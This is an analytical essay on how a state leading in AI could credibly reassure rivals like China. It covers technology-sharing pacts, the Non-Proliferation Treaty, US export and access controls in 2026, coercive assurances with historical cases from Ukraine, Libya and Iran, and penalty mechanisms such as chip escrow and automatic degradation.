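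Paying rivals depends on the leader wanting wealth and on the rival caring mainly about wealth. A leader that wants to dominate would not be satisfied by being rich, and its wealth would make dominating others easier. Some disputes are also about things that growth does not create more of, such as control of Taiwan or the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. A government that expected to lose its independence might not accept any amount of income as compensation.

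### Stafford and Trager's exchange of discoveries

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which a state that is behind agrees not to pursue a particularly powerful technology, and the leading state shares its other discoveries in return. Their draft paper, whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, models the bargain mathematically to find out when each side would have reason to honor it.

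Two states start with different amounts of basic AI knowledge. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery at the frontier has some chance of being the breakthrough to "transformative AI". The state that reaches it first gains a permanent benefit, and the other suffers a permanent loss. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too, especially to a state that has them to itself.

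Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts its own research, the pact ends for good and both race. The leader gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because the laggard receives only technology the leader has already tested.

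### How large the gap can be

Both sides accept the pact only if the gap between them is large enough for the laggard to doubt that it could win a race, but small enough for the leader to fear that the laggard might. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the breakthrough gives the winner 1 per period and takes 4 per period from the loser, while an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share because it will probably win anyway.

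The Goldilocks effect depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are:

- If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race even if the leader offers it nothing.
- If they are worth a moderate amount, a very distant laggard keeps doing research, and the gap often has to fall in a middle range for a pact to work. If accidents are costly enough, the leader may share however large the gap is, just to keep the laggard from causing them.
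- If they are worth a great deal, no gap makes a pact possible, because both sides want discoveries of their own too much.

Raising the stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager lower the loser's harm from 4 to 1 in their example, the leader refuses to share, whatever the gap between it and the laggard, because losing would be less disastrous. With higher stakes, the leader is willing to share with even a fairly distant laggard if the laggard stays out of the race.

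The model measures the gap between rivals in discoveries rather than time, so it doesn't show whether China's present lag of three to seven months falls in the middle range. But China is close enough behind that it might well prefer to race. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing AI technology can encourage a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided, if the technology brings it closer to the leader. Under Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader avoids this by sharing discoveries only as fast as it makes new ones.

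### Why the pact can hold when cash does not

The pact enforces itself because the laggard never falls further behind. Its threat to start racing is as serious in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to share. Payments in cash can lose this protection through a chain of expectations:

1. The leader keeps doing research while the laggard stops, so the gap grows.
2. The laggard eventually falls so far behind that it would not race even without payment, and the leader stops paying.
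3. The laggard can foresee this, so it plans to leave the deal and race just before the gap grows that large.
4. The leader can foresee that too, so it stops paying earlier still, and the reasoning continues back to the start, where neither side agrees to a deal.

Cash can still work if discoveries are rare, because the leader may keep paying long enough to satisfy the laggard. Stafford and Trager find cases in which a payment deal works and a technology deal does not. Sharing technology works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away.

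The pact can also survive some cheating. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but it cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. For some parameter values it still prefers to comply, particularly if the breakthrough is many periods away or accidents are very harmful. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The two sides can then agree that the leader will hand over one discovery every few periods. This works for some parameter values, although a run of bad luck can end the deal by leaving the leader with nothing new to hand over.

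The exchange is self-enforcing because it shares power. The laggard receives the same kind of knowledge that eventually leads to the breakthrough, so its threat to race remains credible. This would also make the exchange hard to accept in Washington, because the leader has to keep its rival close to developing the most dangerous technology.

The model has a more serious limitation for a rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage. The leader stops sharing when it makes the breakthrough, which ends the game and leaves the laggard with a loss in every later period. The laggard agrees because it would probably have lost the race anyway. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, so the pact would last 25 periods on average. If each discovery had a 50 percent chance, the pact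 would last only five periods on average, and the laggard would gain much less by staying in it. The model also doesn't let the laggard attack. A leader might use such a pact to persuade a rival not to race for a time, but a rival that could prevent the breakthrough by force would need further protection for the period after it.

### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

The United States has previously offered dangerous technology in exchange for restraint. After President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in December 1953, the United States helped other countries build research reactors and train nuclear scientists. The recipients promised to use this help peacefully, but they did not have to give up the right to build nuclear weapons without it.

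Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they complied. In exchange, Article IV committed all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes.

Stafford and Trager describe Article IV as a concession that the weaker countries extracted. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of weapons technology. Many other countries objected to a permanent division between those that had the bomb and those that did not. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of the objectors could build nuclear weapons within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to listen. They began revising the treaty in the second half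 of 1967 and added guarantees of civilian nuclear help, and the UN General Assembly approved it the following June. This fits the Goldilocks effect, since the countries that mattered most were close enough to the bomb to be a threat but not so close that they would refuse a deal.

Not every historian agrees that the treaty was such a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite Swango (2014), who argues that when the United States joined, it was not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb and was willing to help some that stayed outside. They reply that the promise of help was essential in persuading the weaker countries to accept the treaty, whatever American officials intended.

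In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed countries within a decade. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the spread, as did alliances in which a nuclear power promised to protect its partners. Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear help was an important reason Egypt and Ukraine showed restraint.

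Kroenig (2009), Fuhrmann (2009), and Brown and Kaplow (2014) provide statistical evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. But Fuhrmann also found that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program, and Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of help persuaded some countries to join agreements against proliferation. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, most major suppliers helped only countries that joined such agreements.

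Both statistical findings may exaggerate the effects. A government that already wants the bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors, and one that does not want it has less reason to stay out of the treaty. Even so, it is plausible that civilian help made it easier to build weapons, while the conditions attached to it gave countries a reason not to. The record therefore supports the later approach of giving help only to countries that accept binding limits and inspections.

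The treaty offers less guidance about a rival like China. It was a bargain between the great powers and much weaker countries, and neither superpower offered the other civilian reactors in exchange for restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept their own arsenals, so neither had to rely on the other's generosity for its safety. Aschenbrenner's offer to a broad group of countries resembles this bargain fairly closely, but with his offer to China, he would be asking a nuclear-armed great power to accept the position that the treaty gave to weaker countries.

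### What American access rules did in 2026

Access to AI would be the easiest benefit for the United States to offer, since its companies already sell it around the world. But in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their main services, according to Dennis and colleagues. A Chinese government considering such an offer would look at how the United States has treated the access that others already had, especially in two decisions in 2026.

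On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an analysis in the law and national security publication Lawfare, concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system for AI models. Yet an executive order had described its framework for early government access to new models as voluntary.

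The episode suggests that a company can keep a promise of access only as long as its government allows it. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its best models available, and it still had to withdraw them. The models' quick return is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the government may reverse such a decision. But 19 days could be a long time for a country that relies on a foreign model for its hospitals or cyber defenses, and a withdrawal during a crisis might last much longer.

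The second decision directly affected Chinese companies, which had avoided American restrictions on importing Nvidia chips by using them in data centers outside China. Since November 19, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), reported that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The report's sources were unnamed, and the company may have reason to exaggerate the harm. But a delay that long would seriously set back a company that relies on computers another government can cut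 off.

Neither decision broke a promise to China, because the United States had never agreed to let Chinese companies rent its chips. A government might treat access it had traded for restraint more carefully than access companies had found for themselves. The decisions are therefore better evidence of what Washington can do, and how quickly, than of whether it would keep a formal agreement.

American policy also loosened and then tightened within a single year. In January, according to TBPN Digest, the administration was considering letting companies sell China chips only one generation behind the latest, and Dubach found that export controls were looser by May. By November the government was restricting chips that had never entered China. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that access depends on who is winning the argument in Washington.

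China would naturally prefer benefits that the United States cannot withdraw. Moonshot, for example, may lose the computers it used, but it keeps the models it has already trained and the skills of its engineers. China would therefore have good reason to ask for chips on its own soil or for downloadable models, which are the forms of sharing that the United States is least willing to grant. It would also have good reason to keep building its own chips whatever the United States offered.

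Remote access to American models would also be of only modest value to China while Chinese models are a few months behind. If the gap grew, access would become more valuable, but the United States would also gain more by withholding it. Dennis and colleagues similarly expect benefit sharing in general to be most contentious when AI matters most to national strategy.

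## Security guarantees and promises not to attack

A rival that fears for its survival will care less about money or chips than about whether the leader means to attack it. The leader could address that fear by promising not to attack. Patell and Guest consider a narrow version, in which the United States would promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy to do so. The United States could still keep its lead and compete in every other way. China would probably want a broader promise that also covered its nuclear forces and data centers, because an attack that disabled both without killing anyone would leave the Chinese state intact but unable to resist later demands.

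A promise to defend another country, unlike a promise not to attack it, commits the leader to fight if someone else attacks that country. The United States has made this promise to Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO. It could persuade an ally to rely on American AI and weapons instead of racing to build its own. It would do little for China, because China most fears an attack by the United States. Defending other countries could also alarm China, for instance if the United States used its most advanced AI to protect Taiwan.

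As a leader becomes more powerful, its security guarantees become easier to believe but its promises not to attack become harder to believe, because it can defend allies and attack rivals more easily.

An outside power could also guarantee an agreement by promising to punish whichever side broke it. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites Barbara Walter's argument that outsiders can end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's security. Great powers have more trouble finding a guarantor strong enough to do the same for them. In 1870 Britain signed treaties with France and Prussia, promising to help defend Belgium if either of them violated its neutrality, and both armies stayed out. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium anyway. Britain kept its promise and went to war, but Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years.

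A guarantor also has to be able to resist pressure from the stronger side. In August 2023 Iran agreed to free five American detainees, and the United States agreed to release $6 billion in frozen Iranian oil revenue through Qatar, which would oversee the money. Iran freed the detainees in September, but before it could use any of the money, Hamas attacked Israel and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. Few countries would be better placed than Qatar to enforce a deal against the United States, and none could do so if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage.

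### The assurance dilemma

A leader would probably combine its promise with a threat, such as telling a rival to limit its AI projects or face sabotage. Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, points out that such a threat works only if the target believes it can avoid punishment by complying. He calls the promise not to punish a target that complies a coercive assurance. If the rival expects sabotage either way, it gains nothing by accepting the limits.

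The assurance dilemma is that steps that make a state's threat believable tend to make its assurance less believable. An army massed on a border shows that a government is serious, but it is also ready to invade even if the other side complies. Similarly, a strong state can easily carry out its threat, but little prevents it from doing so after the target has given in.

This may help explain why powerful states are surprisingly bad at coercion. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how researchers count. The rates could also be low because governments mainly threaten their most stubborn opponents, who would be hard to sway no matter how good the assurance. But American governments seem to neglect assurances. By Pauly's count, the National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 contain 13 times as many threats as assurances.

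A target may suspect that the other side is using talks as cover for an attack it has already decided on. It may also fear that the other side will want to make an example of it. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes to discourage others from taking hostages, even after the crew's release had been secured.

Even a sincere state may fail to keep its word, and Pauly identifies three reasons for this, each with a partial remedy:

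- **Several demands share one punishment.** If China accepted limits on AI but Washington kept its chip controls because of a dispute over Taiwan, China would have gained nothing. The remedy is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that the leader can lift one at a time.
- **Someone else can impose the punishment.** Congress or an ally might reject a deal that the president had made. The president can try to win them over, or keep them out of the talks until both sides have agreed.
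- **Compliance reveals something new.** A rival that admits to a secret data center has given the leader another target and perhaps a reason for further demands. The leader can reduce this fear by privately showing the rival what it already knows.

The third remedy would help with AI inspections, which raise the same fear Soviet leaders had in 1946. If American satellites had already found most of China's large data centers, China would lose little by declaring them. But the remedy would not help with the sites the United States had missed, which are the ones China would most want to hide.

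What the leader demands also affects how easily it can reassure its rival. A state that wants its opponent not to attack can reassure it by leaving things as they are, but a state that wants its opponent to give something up often has to start punishing it and then promise to stop. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, a paper on North Korea, warns that demanding disarmament can undermine efforts to deter an attack. An AI leader that asked only not to be attacked would therefore have an easier promise to make than one that asked its rival to shut down its best laboratories.

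### What happened in South Africa and Iraq

Pauly tests his argument on four countries pressured over their nuclear programs: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and end apartheid. Its leaders expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons, so they refused to join the treaty and secretly built bombs.

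Iraq destroyed its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War and let inspectors in, but it admitted only to what it thought the inspectors already knew. During the 1990s, its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", so he saw no reason to cooperate.

Contrary to the theory, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons program in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly accepts that his theory cannot explain this, and notes that Iran moved some of the work into activities that it could more easily deny. A sufficiently frightened rival might similarly agree to limit its AI projects without believing the leader's promises, while hiding what work it could.

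### Experiments on who believes an assurance

The effects of a state's power and its reputation are hard to separate in the historical cases. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro separated them in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), using a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to harass American forces in the region if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed.

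The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to cause trouble even if the United States gave in. They also chose how firmly the United States should resist.

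| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger, instead of the United States | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement, instead of pressing for more | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

The results match the assurance dilemma. Power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable, while a record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. Overall, power still made participants more willing to give in, because it affected the threat more than the assurance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that this overall effect could reverse when a threat is already highly believable, since extra power would then add little to the threat and still weaken the assurance. A state with a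 decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme example of this situation.

In the experiment, the version of China that broke its agreement also behaved more aggressively, so participants may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken promise. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, avoided this problem by keeping the behavior the same. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

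Learning about the broken commitment lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of people who thought they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, average belief fell by only 0.16 points, and the five-percentage-point drop in the share of believers was not statistically significant. People seem to judge a rival's broken promise more harshly than a friend's, which makes it harder for leaders to reassure a country that already distrusts theirs.

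The damage was also limited in kind. Takei asked about support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and in its citizens. Only three of the eight results were statistically significant, and none showed that China suffered more than Japan. A state that breaks its word may therefore lose credibility but still find others willing to cooperate with it.

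Both experiments are about ordinary disputes, in which every country will still need the others' trust afterwards. In the first, keeping an agreement raised belief in China's assurance nearly twice as much as military superiority lowered it. But that superiority was only regional, and nobody knows how much more trust a state would lose if it could disarm its rivals. As in Quek's experiments, the participants were ordinary Americans, not Chinese officials.

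Cebul and colleagues also accept that a good reputation can solve a commitment problem only if the state values that reputation more than what it would gain by breaking the agreement.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give the warheads up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain made it several promises in return:

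- to respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defense or as the UN Charter allows
- not to use economic pressure to make it serve their own interests
- to seek help for it from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons
- to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments

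Russia broke the central promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, lists both invasions among the clearest public violations of an assurance. President Putin argued in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had promised nothing. His foreign minister later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The text of the promises plainly contradicts the foreign minister's claim, and Putin's argument would let any government escape its promises whenever another country changed leaders irregularly.

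It is more debatable whether the United States and Britain also failed Ukraine, since neither had promised to fight for it. The English text refers to "assurances", which American officials chose because "guarantees" would have suggested NATO-style protection. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means guarantees, and many Ukrainians understandably expected more than consultations.

Ukraine gave up a lasting asset, the warheads, in exchange for a promise that carried no penalty for breaking it. Russia refrained from invading for almost 20 years, until its aims changed. This does not prove that keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasions. Ukraine could not have launched the warheads without first gaining control of them, and trying to do so would have brought heavy pressure from Moscow and Washington.

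### Libya's disarmament and the intervention of 2011

When other governments explain why they distrust American promises, they cite Libya most often. In 2003 its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, was negotiating secretly with the United States and Britain over his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. He feared that admitting to them would give the two countries a reason to invade, as they had just invaded Iraq.

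The negotiators used the remedies Pauly describes. They left Israel and some American hard-liners out of the talks. In October they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and they told Qaddafi's intelligence chief privately instead of announcing it. One of Qaddafi's sons later said this discretion had reassured his father. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December, the threat to Qaddafi became more vivid, but he hesitated instead of giving in faster. Prime Minister Tony Blair called him to reassure him further, and Libya announced its disarmament on December 19.

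The United States never gave Libya a formal written security assurance. President Bush said publicly that leaders who gave up such weapons would "find an open path to better relations", and his government later lifted most sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations. Britain went further in a joint letter of June 2006, in which Britain and Libya each pledged not to threaten or use force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence".

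In 2011 American and British aircraft joined a NATO campaign that helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, whose forces were attacking them. Pauly concludes that both governments broke their word, while Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" did. Britain's defenders can point out that the Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians, and that the letter used the language of the UN Charter, which allows force that the council authorizes. This is a reasonable defense of the first air strikes, but a much weaker one of helping to remove the government, which the council had not authorized.

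President Obama's advisers appear to have given the 2003 bargain almost no thought. According to the memoirs Pauly consulted, none of the senior officials at the decisive meeting raised it. A few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons to avoid an American attack, but the discussion moved on. The promise seems to have failed through neglect. The people who made it had left office, and their successors were dealing with what they saw as an approaching massacre. Libya is an example of what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem.

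In 2018 North Korea's vice foreign minister said the country had sacrificed a great deal to build up its strength "in order not to follow in Libya's footstep". But Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program only four years after Qaddafi's death, so one broken promise does not make every later agreement impossible.

### The Iran deal and its snapback clause

In the nuclear agreement of July 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on its uranium enrichment and closer inspections. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their nuclear-related sanctions, and the American administration agreed not to reimpose its own. Pauly attributes Iran's acceptance partly to better assurances. The negotiators separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and other disputes, and the Obama administration discouraged Israel from attacking. No party promised never to use force against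 Iran.

The agreement included an unusual penalty, known as snapback. Any party that thought Iran was seriously violating the deal could complain to the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain and France could each veto that resolution, so any of them could restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not stop them.

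Iran had no comparable protection. If the United States broke the agreement, Iran could stop complying, but it could not restore the trade and investment it had lost. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and reimposed American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. His administration argued that the deal was too weak and temporary, and that a political agreement the Senate had never approved did not bind a new president. Whatever its legal merits, the second argument would apply equally to an informal American promise about AI.

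Iran waited a year and then began exceeding the limits. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, but most of the council refused to recognize a complaint from a country that had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned the following month. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, arguing among other things that the Europeans had not met their own commitments under the deal.

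By then, Israel and the United States had also attacked Iran directly. Israel began bombing on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. The United States and Iran had been negotiating a new agreement when the bombing began, and another round of talks was due that week. The American strikes did not break the 2015 agreement, which the United States had already left and which contained no promise of nonaggression. But another government might reasonably conclude that negotiating with the United States offers little protection from it.

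Snapback shows that states can design a penalty that is fast and does not depend on everyone's consent. They designed it to punish the weaker side, but in an agreement on AI, the stronger side would be more tempted to cheat later. Its rival would therefore want a penalty that worked just as quickly against the stronger side.

### Promises that states have kept

Failed promises attract more attention than successful ones, so famous cases make guarantees look worse than they are. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. He also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites research in Soviet archives indicating that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept the pledge without the withdrawal from Turkey.

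The United States kept its economic embargo and remained hostile to Cuba's government, but it did not invade during the rest of the Cold War. For most of that time, an invasion would have risked war with the Soviet Union. In the 1990s Cuba no longer had a powerful protector, and the United States still did not invade, though it had much less to gain by then.

The Soviet Union kept a similar bargain in Austria. In 1955 it and the three Western occupying powers withdrew their troops. The Soviet Union did so in exchange for Austrian neutrality, and it never sent its troops back. Promises to defend a country have a good record too. North Korea has not invaded South Korea again since the war ended in 1953, when the United States agreed to defend the South. But American troops have remained there ever since, so the promise has never been tested without them.

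A strong state can also build trust through its conduct after a victory. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria in 1866 and later used treaties to persuade other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. They credit this policy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades. France and Russia formed the alliance after his successors abandoned the policy.

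It is hard to know how much the promises mattered in these cases. The Soviet Union may have had no wish to return to Austria, and the United States might have left Cuba alone without a pledge. In each case, breaking the promise would have brought serious risks or little benefit. Unlike the countries in these successful cases, an AI leader with a decisive advantage might face small risks and expect a very large benefit from breaking its promise.

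### A pledge not to attack each other's AI projects

A rival also needs protection before anyone has a decisive advantage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that the great powers should deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that sought dominance. Mazarr's 2026 RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes nearly the opposite, a formal commitment by the United States and China not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States could make this official doctrine and be open about its military posture, so that China could see it was acting on the doctrine.

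Mazarr thinks threats of sabotage would be unconvincing and dangerous. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there would be no clear threshold for attacking. Each government would therefore be close to paranoid about the other. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to act.

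He sees the pledge as a starting point for other measures, such as cooperation to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, because the two countries trust each other too little for it to solve the problem on its own. The rest of his strategy does not depend on China's good faith. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, make its AI industry and infrastructure hard to destroy.

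The pledge would probably be a greater concession for China than for the United States. China would protect the American lead by giving up the option of sabotage, and in return it would receive a promise that its own, less advanced projects were safe. That promise would have some value to China, but it would not cover what the United States did with its AI after winning the race. Mazarr partly addresses this by suggesting that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. A promise of such restraint would matter more to a rival than the first, but it would also be harder to check in advance.

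The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as preemption. An air strike on a data center obviously would count. A cyberattack that spoiled a training run might look like a software fault, so the victim might never know that the other side had broken the pledge. American chip controls slow China's progress without force, but China could argue that they violate the pledge too.

The United States and China have made narrower promises of this kind before. In 1998 they agreed not to aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other, which neither could verify and either could reverse within minutes. In 2015 they agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but American officials later accused China of starting again. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should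 control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which didn't require either government to give up anything it wanted to do. A pledge to leave the other side's AI alone would be much harder to keep, because a government would have to honor it even when it thought it was about to lose.

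## Making a broken promise costly

A government tempted to break a promise may still keep it if breaking it would bring a large enough loss. The leader could arrange such a loss in advance. It could still exploit its advantage over its rivals, but doing so would trigger the loss. In the signaling game, a penalty at least as large as the gain from domination restrained even an aggressive leader.

The penalty also has to remain a deterrent as the leader grows richer and more powerful. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of what the American economy produces in a year today, but it would be only 0.3 percent if AI made that economy ten times larger. Someone outside the leader's control also has to be able to impose the penalty, because a leader strong enough to dominate its rivals could refuse to pay.

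### Keeping chips in another country

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow with an independent third party and forfeit them if it used AI to destroy another state. They consider the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

If the leader deposits money with a third party, the third party has to decide when to return it. If it returned the money on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then and attack the next day. If it never returned the money, the leader would lose it even after keeping the promise, so the deposit would give the leader no reason for restraint.

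Computing chips avoid this problem because their owner can use them from a distance. American companies could put data centers in a country over which Washington had little influence, and train and run their models there. The host could hold the chips indefinitely while the United States still benefited from them. If the United States attacked its rival, the host would cut the connection and seize or destroy the chips.

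Destroying the chips would be a simpler punishment than seizing them. Seizure would hurt the leader just as much, but the host would gain valuable chips and so have a reason to invent a violation. The United States would also have to protect its models, since a host with physical control of the chips might try to copy the models.

A suitable host would be hard to find. A close ally might be unwilling to punish the United States, and a small neutral country might give in to American pressure, as Qatar did over Iran's oil money. China would have the strongest motive to act, but it could also take the chips whenever it wanted to catch up. Dividing the chips among several countries would limit what any one host could steal and force Washington to pressure all the hosts at once.

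The deposit of chips would have to be very large. In the signaling example, it would have to be worth at least 100 to the leader, or 200 if the leader thought the host had only an even chance of carrying out the punishment.

The deposit would also have to keep growing. If the leader put half of its computing power abroad and its total then doubled every year, an unchanged deposit would be only about 6 percent of the total after three years. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. But the threat of losing artifacts probably wouldn't deter a government that wanted to dominate the world.

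A dominant leader might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. That is harder than striking one, though perhaps not much harder if the host is small and poorly defended. The leader could also prepare by moving its most important work to data centers at home. The host might notice that the chips were idle, which would give the rival some warning.

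Escrow looks more useful as temporary protection. Patell and Guest describe a version in which the United States would get its assets back a set number of years after its AI reached an agreed level. The rival could use those years to negotiate or to improve its own AI. The arrangement would then need to restrain the leader only while its lead was most dangerous, although a rival that failed to catch up would be exposed again once the assets were returned.

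### Locking the leader's own systems after an attack

Automatic degradation would remove the need for a host willing to act. Sensors would monitor for evidence that the leader had launched a first strike, meaning a nuclear or non-nuclear attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. If they detected any, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of the leader's most valuable assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centers.

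Under the snapback clause in the Iran deal, the penalty likewise took effect unless someone stopped it. Chips could work this way too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses chips that need regular authorization from their provider, as a defense against smuggling. If an international body issued the authorizations instead, the leader's chips would stop working when the body withheld authorization.

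A cruder form of this threat may already exist. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States. Patell and Guest note that such access might work as a manual kill switch. However, China could not rely on it for long, because American agencies have strong reason to find and remove the intruders.

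False alarms would be a serious danger. If they had a 1 percent chance of triggering the penalty each year, the chance over a decade would be nearly 10 percent. With a penalty of 100, the leader's expected loss from mistakes over that decade would be about as large as the 10 it would lose in a war. A lock that opened again after a month would make mistakes less harmful, but it would also weaken the punishment.

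Giving a person or body the power to cancel the penalty would help with false alarms, but a leader with overwhelming power might force them to cancel a justified penalty too.

Both sides would also have reasons to deceive the sensors. The leader would want to hide a real attack, while the rival might forge evidence of one and then strike while the leader's systems were locked. Which deception is easier depends on the sensors. The leader might only have to jam a signal, whereas the rival might have to forge a message with a valid digital signature. With radar or earthquake sensors, though, faking a signal could be easier than suppressing every real one. Cyberattacks would make detection harder still, because investigators can take weeks to establish who was responsible.

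The leader could also build replacements that had no lock, though the time and money required would deter it somewhat. Similarly, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that a state with its own chip industry could make unrestricted chips and so gradually leave an agreement that relies on restricted ones, but that other states would have a chance to react. They would have that chance only if they could see the new chips. Patell and Guest suggest that building unlocked systems could trigger the penalty, but the sensors would then have to monitor the leader's laboratories and factories as well as its armed forces.

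### Whether Congress could impose the cost

American law might offer a more familiar way to punish a broken promise, because the president does not control Congress. Patell and Guest propose giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force. A president who attacked a rival in defiance of Congress would probably face a greater political penalty than one who only broke a promise to a foreign government.

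The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending American forces into "hostilities" and to end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it. A successful disarming strike might be over in an afternoon, so the 60-day limit would not affect it.

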